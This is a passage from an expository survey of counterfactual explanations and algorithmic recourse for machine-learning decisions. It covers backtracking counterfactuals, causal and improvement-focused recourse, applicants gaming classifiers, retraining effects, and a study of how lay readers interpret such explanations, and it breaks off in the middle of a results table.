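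Ordinary language allows both readings. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people backtracked more often when asked about the causes of the imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) matches interventions to choosing actions and backtracking to diagnosis, which means working out what circumstances would have had to differ.

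The blood marker shows why both are needed. Suppose the ill patient's marker had been 0 instead of 2. If a drug had lowered it, the patient would still be ill, which is the interventional answer. If no one had interfered, the patient would have been either ill with noise of −2 or healthy with noise of 0. Which is closer to the facts depends on whether a change in disease status counts for more or less than a change of 2 in the noise.

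### The smallest-change search as a special case

Kladny and colleagues turned backtracking into a practical method called DeepBC, short for deep backtracking counterfactuals. It first recovers the background values u from the observed data. It then looks for new values u′ that

minimise Σᵢ dᵢ(u′ᵢ, uᵢ) subject to the equations producing the required value

Here dᵢ measures the change in background variable i. The method searches by replacing the constraint with a penalty weighted by a large λ, as the 2017 search does. Finally, it puts u′ through the equations to obtain every variable in the counterfactual case.

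The resemblance goes further. Suppose the only variables are the input X and a prediction computed from it:

X = g(U), Ŷ = f(X)

The prediction has no background variable of its own, because the computer adds nothing to what it receives. Requiring Ŷ = y′ therefore gives

minimise d(u′, u) subject to f(g(u′)) = y′

If g is invertible, every u′ corresponds to exactly one input x′ = g(u′), and we can write the same problem as

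minimise d(g⁻¹(x′), g⁻¹(x)) subject to f(x′) = y′

This is the smallest-change search, except that it measures distance in the background variables of X. For photographs, g could be a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and distance would then be measured between the lists instead of the pixels. If X is its own background variable, g returns its input unchanged, the distance becomes d(x, x′), and the problem is exactly the 2017 one. If there are several features and each is its own background variable, no feature causes another, which is the independence assumption that Wachter and colleagues acknowledged.

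A loan example shows the effect of the assumption. Suppose savings depend on income, with savings = 0.2 × income + s and all amounts in thousands of pounds. The applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 2 has s = −4. We keep the scales of 10 for income and 2 for savings, and also use 2 for changes in s.

| Result | Income | Savings | Distance in inputs | Distance in background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
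| 2017 search | 45 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Backtracking | 40 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Both results reach the required score of 0.8. Backtracking changes only the background variable of income, and savings rise as a consequence, which adds nothing to the distance. In the 2017 result, savings stay at 2 even though income rises by 15. This is possible only if s falls from −4 to −7, a change that the 2017 distance does not include.

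Fatemi and colleagues object to measuring distance only in the background, because the result may be far from the person's actual data and hard to understand. They instead minimise the distance in the inputs plus λ times the distance in the background. In the loan example, the 2017 result has the lower total when λ is below 0.25, and the backtracking result does when λ is above 0.25. The compromise is reasonable, but somebody has to choose λ.

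Both results in the table still explain only the prediction, because the required value is a value of Ŷ.

### One graph for the outcome and one for the prediction

Kladny and colleagues separate the two kinds of question by drawing two graphs with the same features, X and Z. The first graph contains the true outcome Y and the real causal relations among all three variables. In the second, arrows run from X and Z to the prediction, Ŷ. The first graph can be used to ask what X and Z would have been if Y had been different, and the second to ask the corresponding question about Ŷ. A counterfactual explanation answers the question about Ŷ.

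In the medical case, we can join the graphs into a single chain in which the disease produces the marker and the marker produces the prediction. If the disease had been absent, the patient with a marker of 2 would have had a marker of 0 and a predicted probability of 0.12.

Suppose instead that the prediction had been 0.5. The marker must have been 1, so either the patient was ill with noise of −1 or the patient was healthy with noise of 1. Both possibilities change the noise by the same amount, but the second also changes whether the patient is ill. So in the closest case where the classifier returns 0.5, the patient is still ill.

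A different measure of closeness gives a different answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention an extreme measure that ignores what actually happened, including the evidence of the patient's actual marker of 2, and weights background conditions only by how common they are. Half of all people with a marker of 1 are ill, so the probability of disease would be 0.5, as the classifier predicts.

### Surgery or backtracking?

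Researchers seem to disagree about which kind of counterfactual the 2017 method produces. Wachter and colleagues compare it to Pearl's "mini-surgeries", which are interventions. Kladny and colleagues interpret it as backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say it "does neither".

The first two descriptions apply to different stages of the work. The search is backtracking, because it starts from a required output and works back to inputs that would produce it, while the function f stays intact. The finished sentence describes an intervention on the inputs, in which setting them to x′ gives the output y′. Intervention and backtracking agree for a variable without causes, as they did for X in the three-variable example. They cannot conflict here, because the inputs have no causes in a graph that contains only the inputs and the prediction.

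The third description is about the real features behind the inputs. If income affects savings, an intervention that raised the applicant's income to £45,000 would also raise savings to £5,000, and the score would be 0.95. Backtracking would allow for changes in whatever determines income. The 2017 explanation does neither, since it holds savings at £2,000.

"Neither" is slightly too strong, though, because holding savings fixed while changing income amounts to intervening on both at once, which a computer can easily do to its input fields. von Kügelgen and colleagues also note that their framework can recover a variant of the 2017 proposal by requiring the other features to keep their actual values. The 2017 explanation therefore fits both frameworks, as long as one reads it as a claim about what the classifier receives.

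### Experiments on handwritten digits

Kladny and colleagues first tested DeepBC on images of handwritten digits whose causal equations are known. Thickness is the width of the pen stroke, intensity is its brightness, and thicker strokes are brighter:

intensity = 64 + 191 × σ(2 × thickness + 0.5 × b − 5)

Here b is normally distributed noise and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Thickness depends only on a background variable. The team gave the method the causal graph but not these equations, and trained invertible networks to learn them from data. Another network generates the image from the two values.

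Some arithmetic with the true equations shows what to expect. A digit with a thickness of 2.5 and b = 0 has an intensity of about 160. If its thickness had been 3, its intensity would have been about 204 on either reading, because thickness has no causes in the model. If we suppose instead that the intensity had been 204, an intervention leaves the thickness at 2.5. Backtracking with squared changes in the two background variables gives a thickness of about 2.97 and leaves the small remainder to b. (The learned background variables have a different scale, so the trained method would divide the change somewhat differently.)

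In the experiments, raising the intensity by intervention produced images with bright but unusually thin strokes, which rarely occur in the data. Backtracking changed thickness and intensity together, and the results looked like real examples. As the team penalized changes to the background variable for thickness more heavily, the backtracking results approached the interventional ones.

They then trained the same kind of model with the arrow reversed, so that intensity caused thickness, and asked what would have happened if the thickness had been different. With the correct graph, only the background of thickness can alter thickness, so the background of intensity stays as it was and the answer cannot depend on the distance measure used for changes in the background. With the reversed arrow, intensity is upstream of thickness, so the method also changed the background of intensity. The size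 of that change depended on the distance measure, and the resulting intensities were wrong.

Without the true equations it would have been hard to notice this failure, because the reversed model still returns plausible-looking pairs of values.

### Experiments on faces

The second set of experiments used photographs of celebrities with four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. In the graph, which the team took from earlier work, age and gender affect beard and baldness. No one knows the true equations for these effects. The team trained classifiers to recognise each attribute in the photographs and used their scores as the attribute values, so the "true" variables in this experiment are themselves predictions.

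In one example, the team asked what would have been different if an elderly woman had had a beard. They used a version of DeepBC that changes at most two background variables. It changed gender and kept age, which increased baldness because the learned equations make baldness more likely in old men. For comparison, they trained a model to predict each attribute from the other three and searched for the smallest change in those attributes. This search also changed gender but left baldness unchanged.

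In another example, both methods had to remove a man's beard. DeepBC attributed the change to the background variable for beards and barely changed the other attributes, which is sensible because many men have no beard. The comparison method predicts a beard entirely from the other attributes, so it had to change one of them, and it changed his gender. Unlike a prediction, a true outcome can differ for reasons that the features don't record.

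The team also compared the methods on 500 random cases. The table gives the average squared changes in the attributes and in the background variables, and a measure of how improbable the result is under the learned model. Lower values are better on all three measures.

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in background | Improbability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over attributes | 1.778 | 2.304 | 0.984 |
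| Search over images | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.153 |
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC, wrong graph | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| DeepBC, assumed graph | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.301 |

DeepBC with the assumed graph made the smallest changes in the background, but this is close to what it minimises, and the measure relies on the same learned equations. The result therefore confirms that the method works as designed, but is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are true. A deliberately wrong graph scored almost the same, at 0.504 against 0.498 for the assumed graph. Using absolute instead of squared changes widened the gap to 0.400 against 0.310. The wrong graph could still matter a great deal in an individual case, as with the elderly woman, where it led to changes in all four attributes.

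### Comparing explanations with a known causal model

A more direct test is to simulate data from known equations, generate ordinary counterfactual explanations and check whether the changes they describe would alter the true outcome. Smith (2023) did this for students in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*. Each student had a numerical result and belonged to one of two classes depending on whether it reached the average. Smith trained a logistic regression to predict the class and used DiCE to find input changes that altered the prediction. He then worked out each student's background values, applied DiCE's changes as interventions and recomputed the true result.

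Smith repeated this for three causal structures that differed in how two of the seven features, x₃ and x₇, related to the outcome.

| Structure | Relations | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | x₇ causes x₃, which causes the outcome | 3 of 10 |
| Fork | x₃ causes both x₇ and the outcome | 2 of 10 |
| Collider | x₇ and the outcome both cause x₃ | 5 of 10 |

A conflict means that the prediction changed class but the true outcome did not end up in the newly predicted class. In the collider structure, x₃ is an effect of the outcome, like the blood marker, and all five conflicts involved a change to x₃.

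The number of conflicts counted for the collider is probably too low. Two of the cases counted as agreements changed only x₇, which does not appear in the equation for the outcome, yet Smith reports that the outcome rose from 64.1 to 73.1. If the outcome stays at 64.1, as it should under the equation, both cases are conflicts. That would bring the conflicts to 7 of 10 for the collider and 12 of 30 overall, instead of 10 of 30.

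Other conflicts have less to do with causal structure. In one chain case, the recomputed outcome was 79.08, just above the threshold of 79.07. In one fork case, DiCE lowered a feature that does affect the outcome, but the outcome fell only to 95.7, still above the threshold of 93.6. This student's background noise, which the classifier had no information about, added 2.1 points. Even an explanation that changes only real causes can therefore be wrong about an individual's true outcome.

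Smith, who did the calculations by hand, calls the results inconclusive and recommends repeating the study with 500 to 1,000 cases. The conflict rates depend on invented equations, so they are weak evidence of how often explanations would mislead people in practice.

Smith's choice of intervention as the standard is also open to debate. He discusses an explanation that raises someone's education to a master's degree. Other researchers want the person's age to rise too, because getting a degree takes time. Smith replies that an intervention on education cuts its link to age, so age should stay the same. The disagreement is largely about whether to use an interventional counterfactual or a backtracking one, which can make the person older.

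### What a causal answer requires

To answer questions about the true outcome, DeepBC needs a correct causal graph, which data alone generally can't supply. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that backtracking needs less causal knowledge than intervention does, because it depends only on how the background variables determine the other variables, not on the causal paths through which they do so. For example, if X and Y both always equal a single background variable, backtracking gives the same answers whether X causes Y, Y causes X or neither causes the other. In the digits, however, thickness and intensity each have their own background variable, so reversing the arrow between them changes what each background variable affects, which changes the answers.

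The method also assumes that the graph omits no common causes. Suppose an unrecorded condition makes the disease more likely and also raises the marker, while the disease itself raises the marker by only 0.5. Sick people may still average 2 points more than healthy people, so a model that leaves out the condition would learn the old equation. Under that equation, the patient with a marker of 2 would have had a marker of 0 without the disease, but the correct value is 1.5.

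Even with the right graph and no hidden causes, different equations can fit the same data. Suppose the noise raises the marker in healthy people and lowers it in sick people:

marker = noise if healthy, marker = 2 − noise if ill

Because the noise is symmetric around 0, this equation produces the same distribution of markers in both groups as the original. An ill patient with a marker of 3 now has noise of −1, and without the disease would have had a marker of −1 instead of 1. No amount of data on who is ill and what their markers are could distinguish the two equations. Even an experiment that gave people the disease at random could not, since nobody can be observed both with and without the disease at the same moment. The answer of 0 for the patient with a marker of 2 looked secure because that patient's noise is 0 under both equations.

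Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that observational data determine the equations only under certain further conditions. They also assume that each equation is invertible. If a variable were the square of its background variable, an observed value of 4 could have come from 2 or −2, and the method could not determine which.

Finally, someone has to choose which alternative background condition to compare with a person's actual one. Data can show how common each condition is, but de Aguas and Jullum emphasise that they do not generally determine this choice. Their proposal makes part of the choice explicit by having the user list the background variables that may change. All the others keep their actual values.

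In the three-variable example, suppose again that Y had been 3. If only b may change, Z would have been 3, and if only a may change, Z would have been 4. If only c may change, there is no answer, because c has no effect on Y. Restricting the list of variables that may change keeps irrelevant changes out of an explanation, but a list that is too short can rule out every way the supposed event could have happened.

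## Acting on the explanation when a new decision need not mean a better outcome

Recourse is advice on what a person can do to have an unfavourable decision reversed. A counterfactual explanation concerns the data on file on the day of the decision, while recourse concerns what the person does over the following months or years. If a lender would have approved a loan at an income of £45,000, that explanation can easily be read as advice to earn £45,000. Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions that people make when they treat a counterfactual explanation as recourse.

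### What the advice assumes

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Someone who wants a higher income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours, but the explanation does not help them choose. How long a change takes also matters. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. If they need the loan now and already have an offer of a better-paid job, income is the more useful feature to mention.

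Another assumption is that people can change one feature and keep the rest constant. But the applicant who changes jobs for a higher salary loses their years of employment. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise gains both income and years of employment, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation states. An applicant who hears only about income may not know that the lender also considers length of employment, and so has no reason to protect it.

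Lenders also retrain their models, although people assume the models will stay the same. The lenders' own explanations may be part of the reason, because explanations can change how borrowers behave. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat an explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This protects the applicant, but it could be expensive for the lender if the changes did not make the applicant more likely to repay.

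Advice based on a counterfactual explanation treats the decision as a yes or no and ignores the rest of the person's life. A lender also sets an interest rate, and an applicant who wants a loan only at a low rate gains little from learning how to qualify for a high one. The lender can choose to explain how to reach the rate that earns it the most. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should probably not stay in the old one to improve a credit file. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information to respect people's autonomy would invade their privacy.

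### Causal recourse

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address the assumption that features change separately. In their example, as at Beckers's bank, a loan requires salary plus five times the account balance to be at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

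If 30% of any extra salary goes into savings, as in Beckers's example, a salary of $85,000 brings the balance to $28,000 and the total to exactly the $225,000 the bank requires. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the raise in the explanation is $25,000. That larger raise, to $100,000, would bring the balance to $32,500 and the total to $262,500, far more than required.

To match the explanation exactly, with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $25,000, the applicant would have to spend the extra $7,500. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the listed changes produces the counterfactual input only if the changed features do not affect other features. The balance does not affect the salary here, so saving $5,000 works as the explanation implies.

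Ignoring these effects can also make advice too weak. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so half a unit more income would be enough if spending stayed the same. But if people spend a fraction α of any extra income, the applicant needs 0.5/(1 − α) more. This is 1 unit when α is 0.5 and 2.5 units when α is 0.8, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more.

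Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(xₐ) giving the favourable decision

Here a is an intervention on one or more features, and xₐ is the person's data after the intervention. The method finds xₐ with the three steps from the previous section: abduction, action and prediction. These steps require the equations that connect the features, and they require that there are no hidden common causes.

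This is better advice about how to get the loan, but it still concerns only the prediction. The constraint contains f but not the true outcome Y, and the example has no equation for repayment. The bank would approve the applicant at $85,000, but the calculation doesn't show whether the applicant would then be more likely to repay.

### Acceptance without improvement

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes between acceptance, a favourable change in the prediction, and improvement, a favourable change in the true outcome. Gaming is an action that brings acceptance without improvement, such as taking a drug that lowers a blood marker but does not affect the disease.

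Their example is a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts they do not have Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. In this deliberately simple setup, 91% of vaccinated people and 9% of unvaccinated people are free of infection, and the presence or absence of symptoms matches infection status 95% of the time. A logistic regression trained on 2,000 simulated visitors admits everyone without symptoms and turns away everyone else, whether or not they are vaccinated.

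Getting vaccinated takes an effort of 0.5, and suppressing symptoms takes 0.1. People with symptoms who follow causal recourse therefore suppress them, for instance with cough drops. They all get in, but they are no healthier. The model's accuracy for these people drops from about 95% to about 5%, because its prediction is now correct only for those who were never infected.

Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions, in which people change a feature in a different way from the one the decision maker expected. In the hospital, however, the advice itself is to game the model, and a visitor could follow it in good faith. König and colleagues think gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

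The hospital could discourage gaming by making its model rely less on symptoms, but that would make the model less accurate, because symptoms are very informative about people who have not suppressed them. König and colleagues change the advice instead.

### Requiring improvement

Their method, improvement-focused recourse, replaces the constraint on the prediction with one on the true outcome:

minimise cost(a) subject to γ(a) ≥ the required confidence

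Here γ(a) is the probability that the true outcome Y will be favourable after action a. Only actions on causes of Y can change Y. Every action takes some effort, and the method looks for the solution that takes the least, so it never recommends an action on a variable that does not cause Y, such as taking cough drops.

How γ is calculated depends on how much one knows. With only the causal graph, γ is an average over people who share the features that the action does not affect. The hospital example has no such features, so γ for vaccination is the average for everyone, 0.91. With the full equations, the calculation also uses the person's own data. Under these equations, vaccination protects 91% of people and has the reverse effect on the other 9%. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is almost certainly infected, and therefore almost certainly one of the 91%, which raises γ for that visitor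 to 0.995.

Under certain conditions, improvement also leads to acceptance. If there are no hidden common causes, acting on the causes of Y does not change how the features relate to Y. An optimal model therefore remains accurate for people who have acted, provided that it has seen cases like theirs, and their average score equals γ. Suppose a share η of them score above the threshold t. Their scores are at most 1 and everyone else's are at most t, so

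γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t, which rearranges to η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the people who act. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers this guarantee to 75%, and there is no guarantee if γ is no higher than t.

This guarantee applies to a group. A guarantee for one person needs a different predictor, because an ordinary model does not use the person's starting point. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂. Y equals X₁ plus either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and X₂ equals Y plus either 0 or 1 in the same way, but cannot exceed 2. Someone with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2 must have Y = 1, so raising X₁ to 1 is certain to raise Y to 2. An ordinary model uses only the new values, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, and gives a probability of two thirds that Y is 2 (the paper gives one half). König and colleagues propose a predictor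 that also uses the person's earlier data and the action they took.

They considered requiring both improvement and acceptance but decided against it. If improvement already leads to acceptance, requiring acceptance as well is redundant. If it does not, requiring acceptance would withhold a real chance to improve because of a weakness in the model.

They also respond to the proposal that explanations should be promises. A lender that promises to accept people who game its model commits itself to wrong decisions. Without a promise, people may spend effort on gaming the model and still face refusal when it changes. Any accurate model will predict better outcomes for people who really improve, so promising to accept them costs the lender much less.

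### What the simulations found

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people on each. They wrote the causal equations themselves, so they could calculate each person's true outcome after that person acted. In the first dataset below, every feature is a cause of the outcome, and in the next, one feature is an effect of it. In the programmer data, experience and education produce skill, and skill produces activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The Covid data include vaccinations and symptoms.

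The table gives the average results. For causal and improvement-focused recourse, it shows the versions that use the full equations, with a required confidence of 0.95. "Other models" are models with similar accuracy that the team trained on the same data.

| Data | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
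| All causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One effect | Counterfactual explanation | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| One effect | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| One effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programmers | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
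| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

For the programmers, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). Everyone who followed this advice got an interview, but nobody became more skilled. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience. The paper describes improvement rates as close to zero wherever people could game the classifier and benefit from it. This holds for the programmer and Covid data, but in the dataset with one effect, 17% to 25% of people improved under the two methods that aim for acceptance.

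Even when every feature was a cause, so that gaming was impossible, fewer than half of the people who followed those two methods improved. The easiest way to reach a threshold of 0.5 is to stop right at it, where a good outcome is only about as likely as a bad one.

The other models represent what a lender might get by refitting its model without any new data. On three datasets they rejected between a quarter and two fifths of the people who had followed counterfactual explanations, but at most 2% of those who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The paper's discussion does not mention an exception in the Covid data, where the other models accepted nearly everyone who had gamed the original model, slightly more than the 95% they accepted after real improvement.

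Real improvement usually took more effort. For programmers it took about a hundred times as much as causal recourse, although this ratio depends on the effort weights the team chose, which were 5 for a unit of education or experience and 0.0001 for a commit. When the required confidence was lowered to 0.75, improvement took slightly less effort than causal recourse in the dataset with one effect (2.16 against 2.28), and 77% of people improved instead of 25%.

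All these results assume correct causal knowledge. Advice aimed at acceptance can fail badly even when the adviser knows the true equations, but the results don't show how well improvement-focused recourse works when the adviser's equations are wrong.

### When many people follow the advice

When a lender retrains its model, the new training data will eventually include people who acted on its advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the advice. In its example, a company that interviews software engineers tells some rejected applicants to get a master's degree and others to be more active on GitHub. A degree teaches people something, but free tools can produce daily GitHub commits automatically. If many applicants use these tools, GitHub activity will stop indicating skill, the retrained model will give it no weight,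 and the people who followed the GitHub advice will be rejected again.

The paper calls a recourse method performatively valid if rejected people who follow its recommendations, and whom the original model would then accept, are still accepted after retraining. This must hold for the best possible model trained on any mixture of the original data and data from rejected people who have followed the recommendations.

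In the hospital example, a small share of the data is enough to break this condition. In the original population, 65% of unvaccinated people without symptoms are uninfected, so the model admits them. Among unvaccinated people who have taken cough drops to hide their symptoms, only 0.5% are uninfected. Once people who took cough drops make up more than about 2.3% of the training data, most of the unvaccinated people without symptoms in those data are infected, and the best model rejects them. In the 2022 paper, the hospital's model was retrained on equal numbers of people from before and after the advice, and it then rejected everyone who was not vaccinated. The advice then worked only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those who received it.

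König and colleagues prove that recourse is valid in this sense if, once people's new features are known, knowing which action they took gives no further information about their outcome. Acting on an effect of the outcome, such as symptoms or GitHub activity, can violate this condition.

Advice to act on a cause can also change how a retrained model scores applicants if the choice of advice depends on an effect. Suppose the company recommends a degree only to people with little GitHub activity, and that activity varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to skill. If two graduates have the same activity today, the one who received the recommendation had little activity last year, which suggests slightly less skill. When many people who followed the recommendation reapply, the retrained model will give graduates with that level of activity a lower score.

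In their experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often became invalid after retraining, while improvement-focused recourse remained valid for a wide range of causal models. They advise recommending only actions that change causes of the outcome. They also cite a result by Fokkema and others that offering recourse typically makes even the best possible classifier less accurate, which gives the lender its own reason to care what it recommends.

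Another approach is to look for a model that stays the same when it is retrained on the responses it provokes. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model stable. A one-feature example shows how retraining can lead to a stable model. Suppose everyone has a true outcome of 1 and an honest figure of 1, the model multiplies the figure by a weight, and people inflate the figure by 10 times that weight.

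| Round | Weight | Figure people report | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 11.0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Limit | 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.27 |

When the weight is high, people inflate the figure and it becomes less informative, so retraining lowers the weight. People then inflate the figure less, and retraining raises the weight again. The swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.27. The model's scores are then accurate, but everyone still has to inflate the figure, because someone who reported it honestly would score only 0.27.

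Avasarala and colleagues allow actions to affect other features and the true outcome. They tested their approach on simulated loan applications with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, varying κ, which controls how strongly people respond. On the loan data, full retraining settled quickly for small values of κ but never settled when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds for every value tested. Adjusting the model slightly in each round, instead of retraining it fully, gave steadier progress on both datasets.

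Their theory guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 10⁻⁸, so the evidence for larger values comes entirely from these experiments. Stable models also performed better than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew with κ. But the "true outcomes" for the Taiwanese clients were default probabilities predicted by a logistic regression, and the team also used regression to estimate the strength of the causal effects. The results therefore show that retraining can converge if the assumed effects are right, but not that real borrowers would become more likely to repay.

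### How much causal knowledge is enough

How much causal knowledge is needed depends on the claim. Running the model on altered data requires none. Predicting whether an action will lead to acceptance by the current model requires knowing how the action changes the model's other inputs. Predicting whether the action will improve the true outcome requires a causal graph that includes that outcome and omits no common causes.

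A correct causal graph is useful even without equations. König and colleagues showed in 2022 that if causal recourse is restricted to causes of Y and guarantees a score of at least 0.5 within a group, it also gives that group at least a 50% chance of improvement. A lender with such a graph could avoid recommending gaming and tell applicants the odds of improvement for people like them.

Working out the odds for one particular person requires more information. Plečko and colleagues compare two possible sets of equations for an action X, which is 0 or 1, and a feature W. In both, W = U when X is 0, where U is normally distributed with mean 0. When X is 1, W is 1 + U in the first version and 1 − U in the second. As with the two marker equations in the previous section, not even a randomised experiment could distinguish them. Suppose the model accepts people whose W is at least 1, and someone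 has X = 0 and W = 0.5. If this person changes X to 1, W rises to 1.5 in the first version and they are accepted, but in the second W stays at 0.5 and they are rejected. Yet in both versions, setting X to 1 for everyone would lead to acceptance for half of the population.

They also question whether recourse should be a counterfactual about a person whose circumstances are otherwise fixed. In their example, a student who didn't attend office hours fails an exam, then attends them and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is the same, but their sleep and stress may not be. A counterfactual about the first exam would hold all three constant, whereas advice about the retake has to allow for changes in sleep and stress.

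Records of the same people before and after they acted would help with both problems. Plečko and colleagues show how to estimate the effects of recourse without such records, by assuming that a person's results before and after acting are related in a particular statistical form. With the records, one can test this assumption and, if it fails, estimate the effects without it. Lenders may be able to collect such records because they see many applicants more than once.

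The causal graph may also be uncertain. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) consider a mortgage applicant whose lender cannot tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both. The method lists the graphs that fit the data equally well and looks for one action that works under all of them without too much effort.

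With more features, there is often no such action, or the search does not find one. In simulations with three features connected by linear equations, the method found an action for about 91% of people, and about 99% of these actions worked. With a chain of 20 features, it found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of these worked. When an action had to work under only 80% of the graphs, the method found one for 436 people, but only 184 worked. All 436 actions passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but the true graph was often among the 20% under which an action could fail.

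In simulated loan applications where applicants could not change their savings directly, the strict method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 applicants when there were eight possible graphs. Relaxing the requirement to success under half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more applicants succeeded.

Even with the correct graph, recommended actions can fail if the equations are wrong. In one test, Li and colleagues supplied the correct graph for a system with curved relationships. When they fitted straight lines, 65% of the recommended actions worked, compared with 99% when they fitted flexible curves. In all these tests, an action counted as successful if it led the model to accept. Guaranteeing that an action improves the true outcome would also require knowing where that outcome belongs in each graph.

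Most methods also leave out the time that actions take to have an effect. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that recourse should account for this delay. Beretta also points out that more ambitious causal claims need stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly. A lender that is unsure of its causal graph can still give an honest counterfactual explanation, but should not present it as advice.

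### Contesting a decision

The 2022 paper by König and colleagues acknowledges that people who want to contest a decision need something different from recourse. They want to know whether the decision was right by legal, moral or common-sense standards, so their explanation has to be faithful to the model. An explanation meant for recourse also has to fit the world outside the model.

In the paper's example, someone is refused entry to an event because a model predicts a high risk of Covid, relying on a spurious link with the person's country of origin. Improvement-focused recourse would recommend vaccination, which is sensible but does not reveal the fault. A plain counterfactual explanation could show that the model would have predicted a lower risk if the person had come from a different country. Because country of origin does not cause infection, a method limited to causes would leave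 it out.

Leaving causal knowledge out of the explanation, as Wachter and colleagues do, is most justified when someone wants to contest the decision. That person is often looking for a link that the model relies on but that has no causal basis, and a method that keeps only real causes would remove the evidence of it.

To make their advice more practical, methods for recourse commonly exclude features that people cannot change, such as age and race. Barocas and colleagues warn that focusing on what is easiest to change can conceal that a decision depended on race, and can mislead people into thinking the result was under their control. They contrast this with American credit law, which requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. Official guidance allows a lender to choose these by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, so the reasons can include serious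 weaknesses that the applicant cannot fix quickly.

König and colleagues suggest giving people who want to contest a decision several counterfactual explanations in addition to recourse. The earlier example of the black applicant whose nearest counterfactual left out race shows why both are useful. If a higher income helps people repay, "earn £50,000" is good advice, but an applicant who received only that advice would never find out that the model had lowered their score because of their race.

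## Wording the explanation for the person who receives it

An applicant can read a lender's explanation as advice even if the lender didn't intend it that way. People often use counterfactuals to say what caused something. A runner who says "if I had taken a different painkiller, I would have won" is blaming the painkiller. Someone who hears "if your income had been £45,000" may draw a similar conclusion about income and loans.

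### What people recommend after reading an explanation

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments to test whether counterfactual explanations change people's beliefs about real-world causes. In the first, 93 people from the UK and Ireland imagined that a friend named Tom had asked them how to increase his salary, and they considered nine factors. Some were likely causes of a higher salary, such as an advanced degree or the sector Tom works in. Others were more likely to be effects of one, such as expensive clothes or a rented penthouse, and some seemed irrelevant, such as a smart watch or an office plant. The remaining factors were sleep, expensive haircuts and frequent skiing.

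A control group of 30 people read nothing about AI. A prediction group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. An explanation group of 32 learned the same and read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, they read that the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned a plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The recommendation rating measured causal belief. People who rent penthouses probably earn more than average, but few would advise a friend to rent one to get a raise.

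The table gives the p-values for the differences between groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ.

| Groups compared | Expectation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | .03 | .74 |
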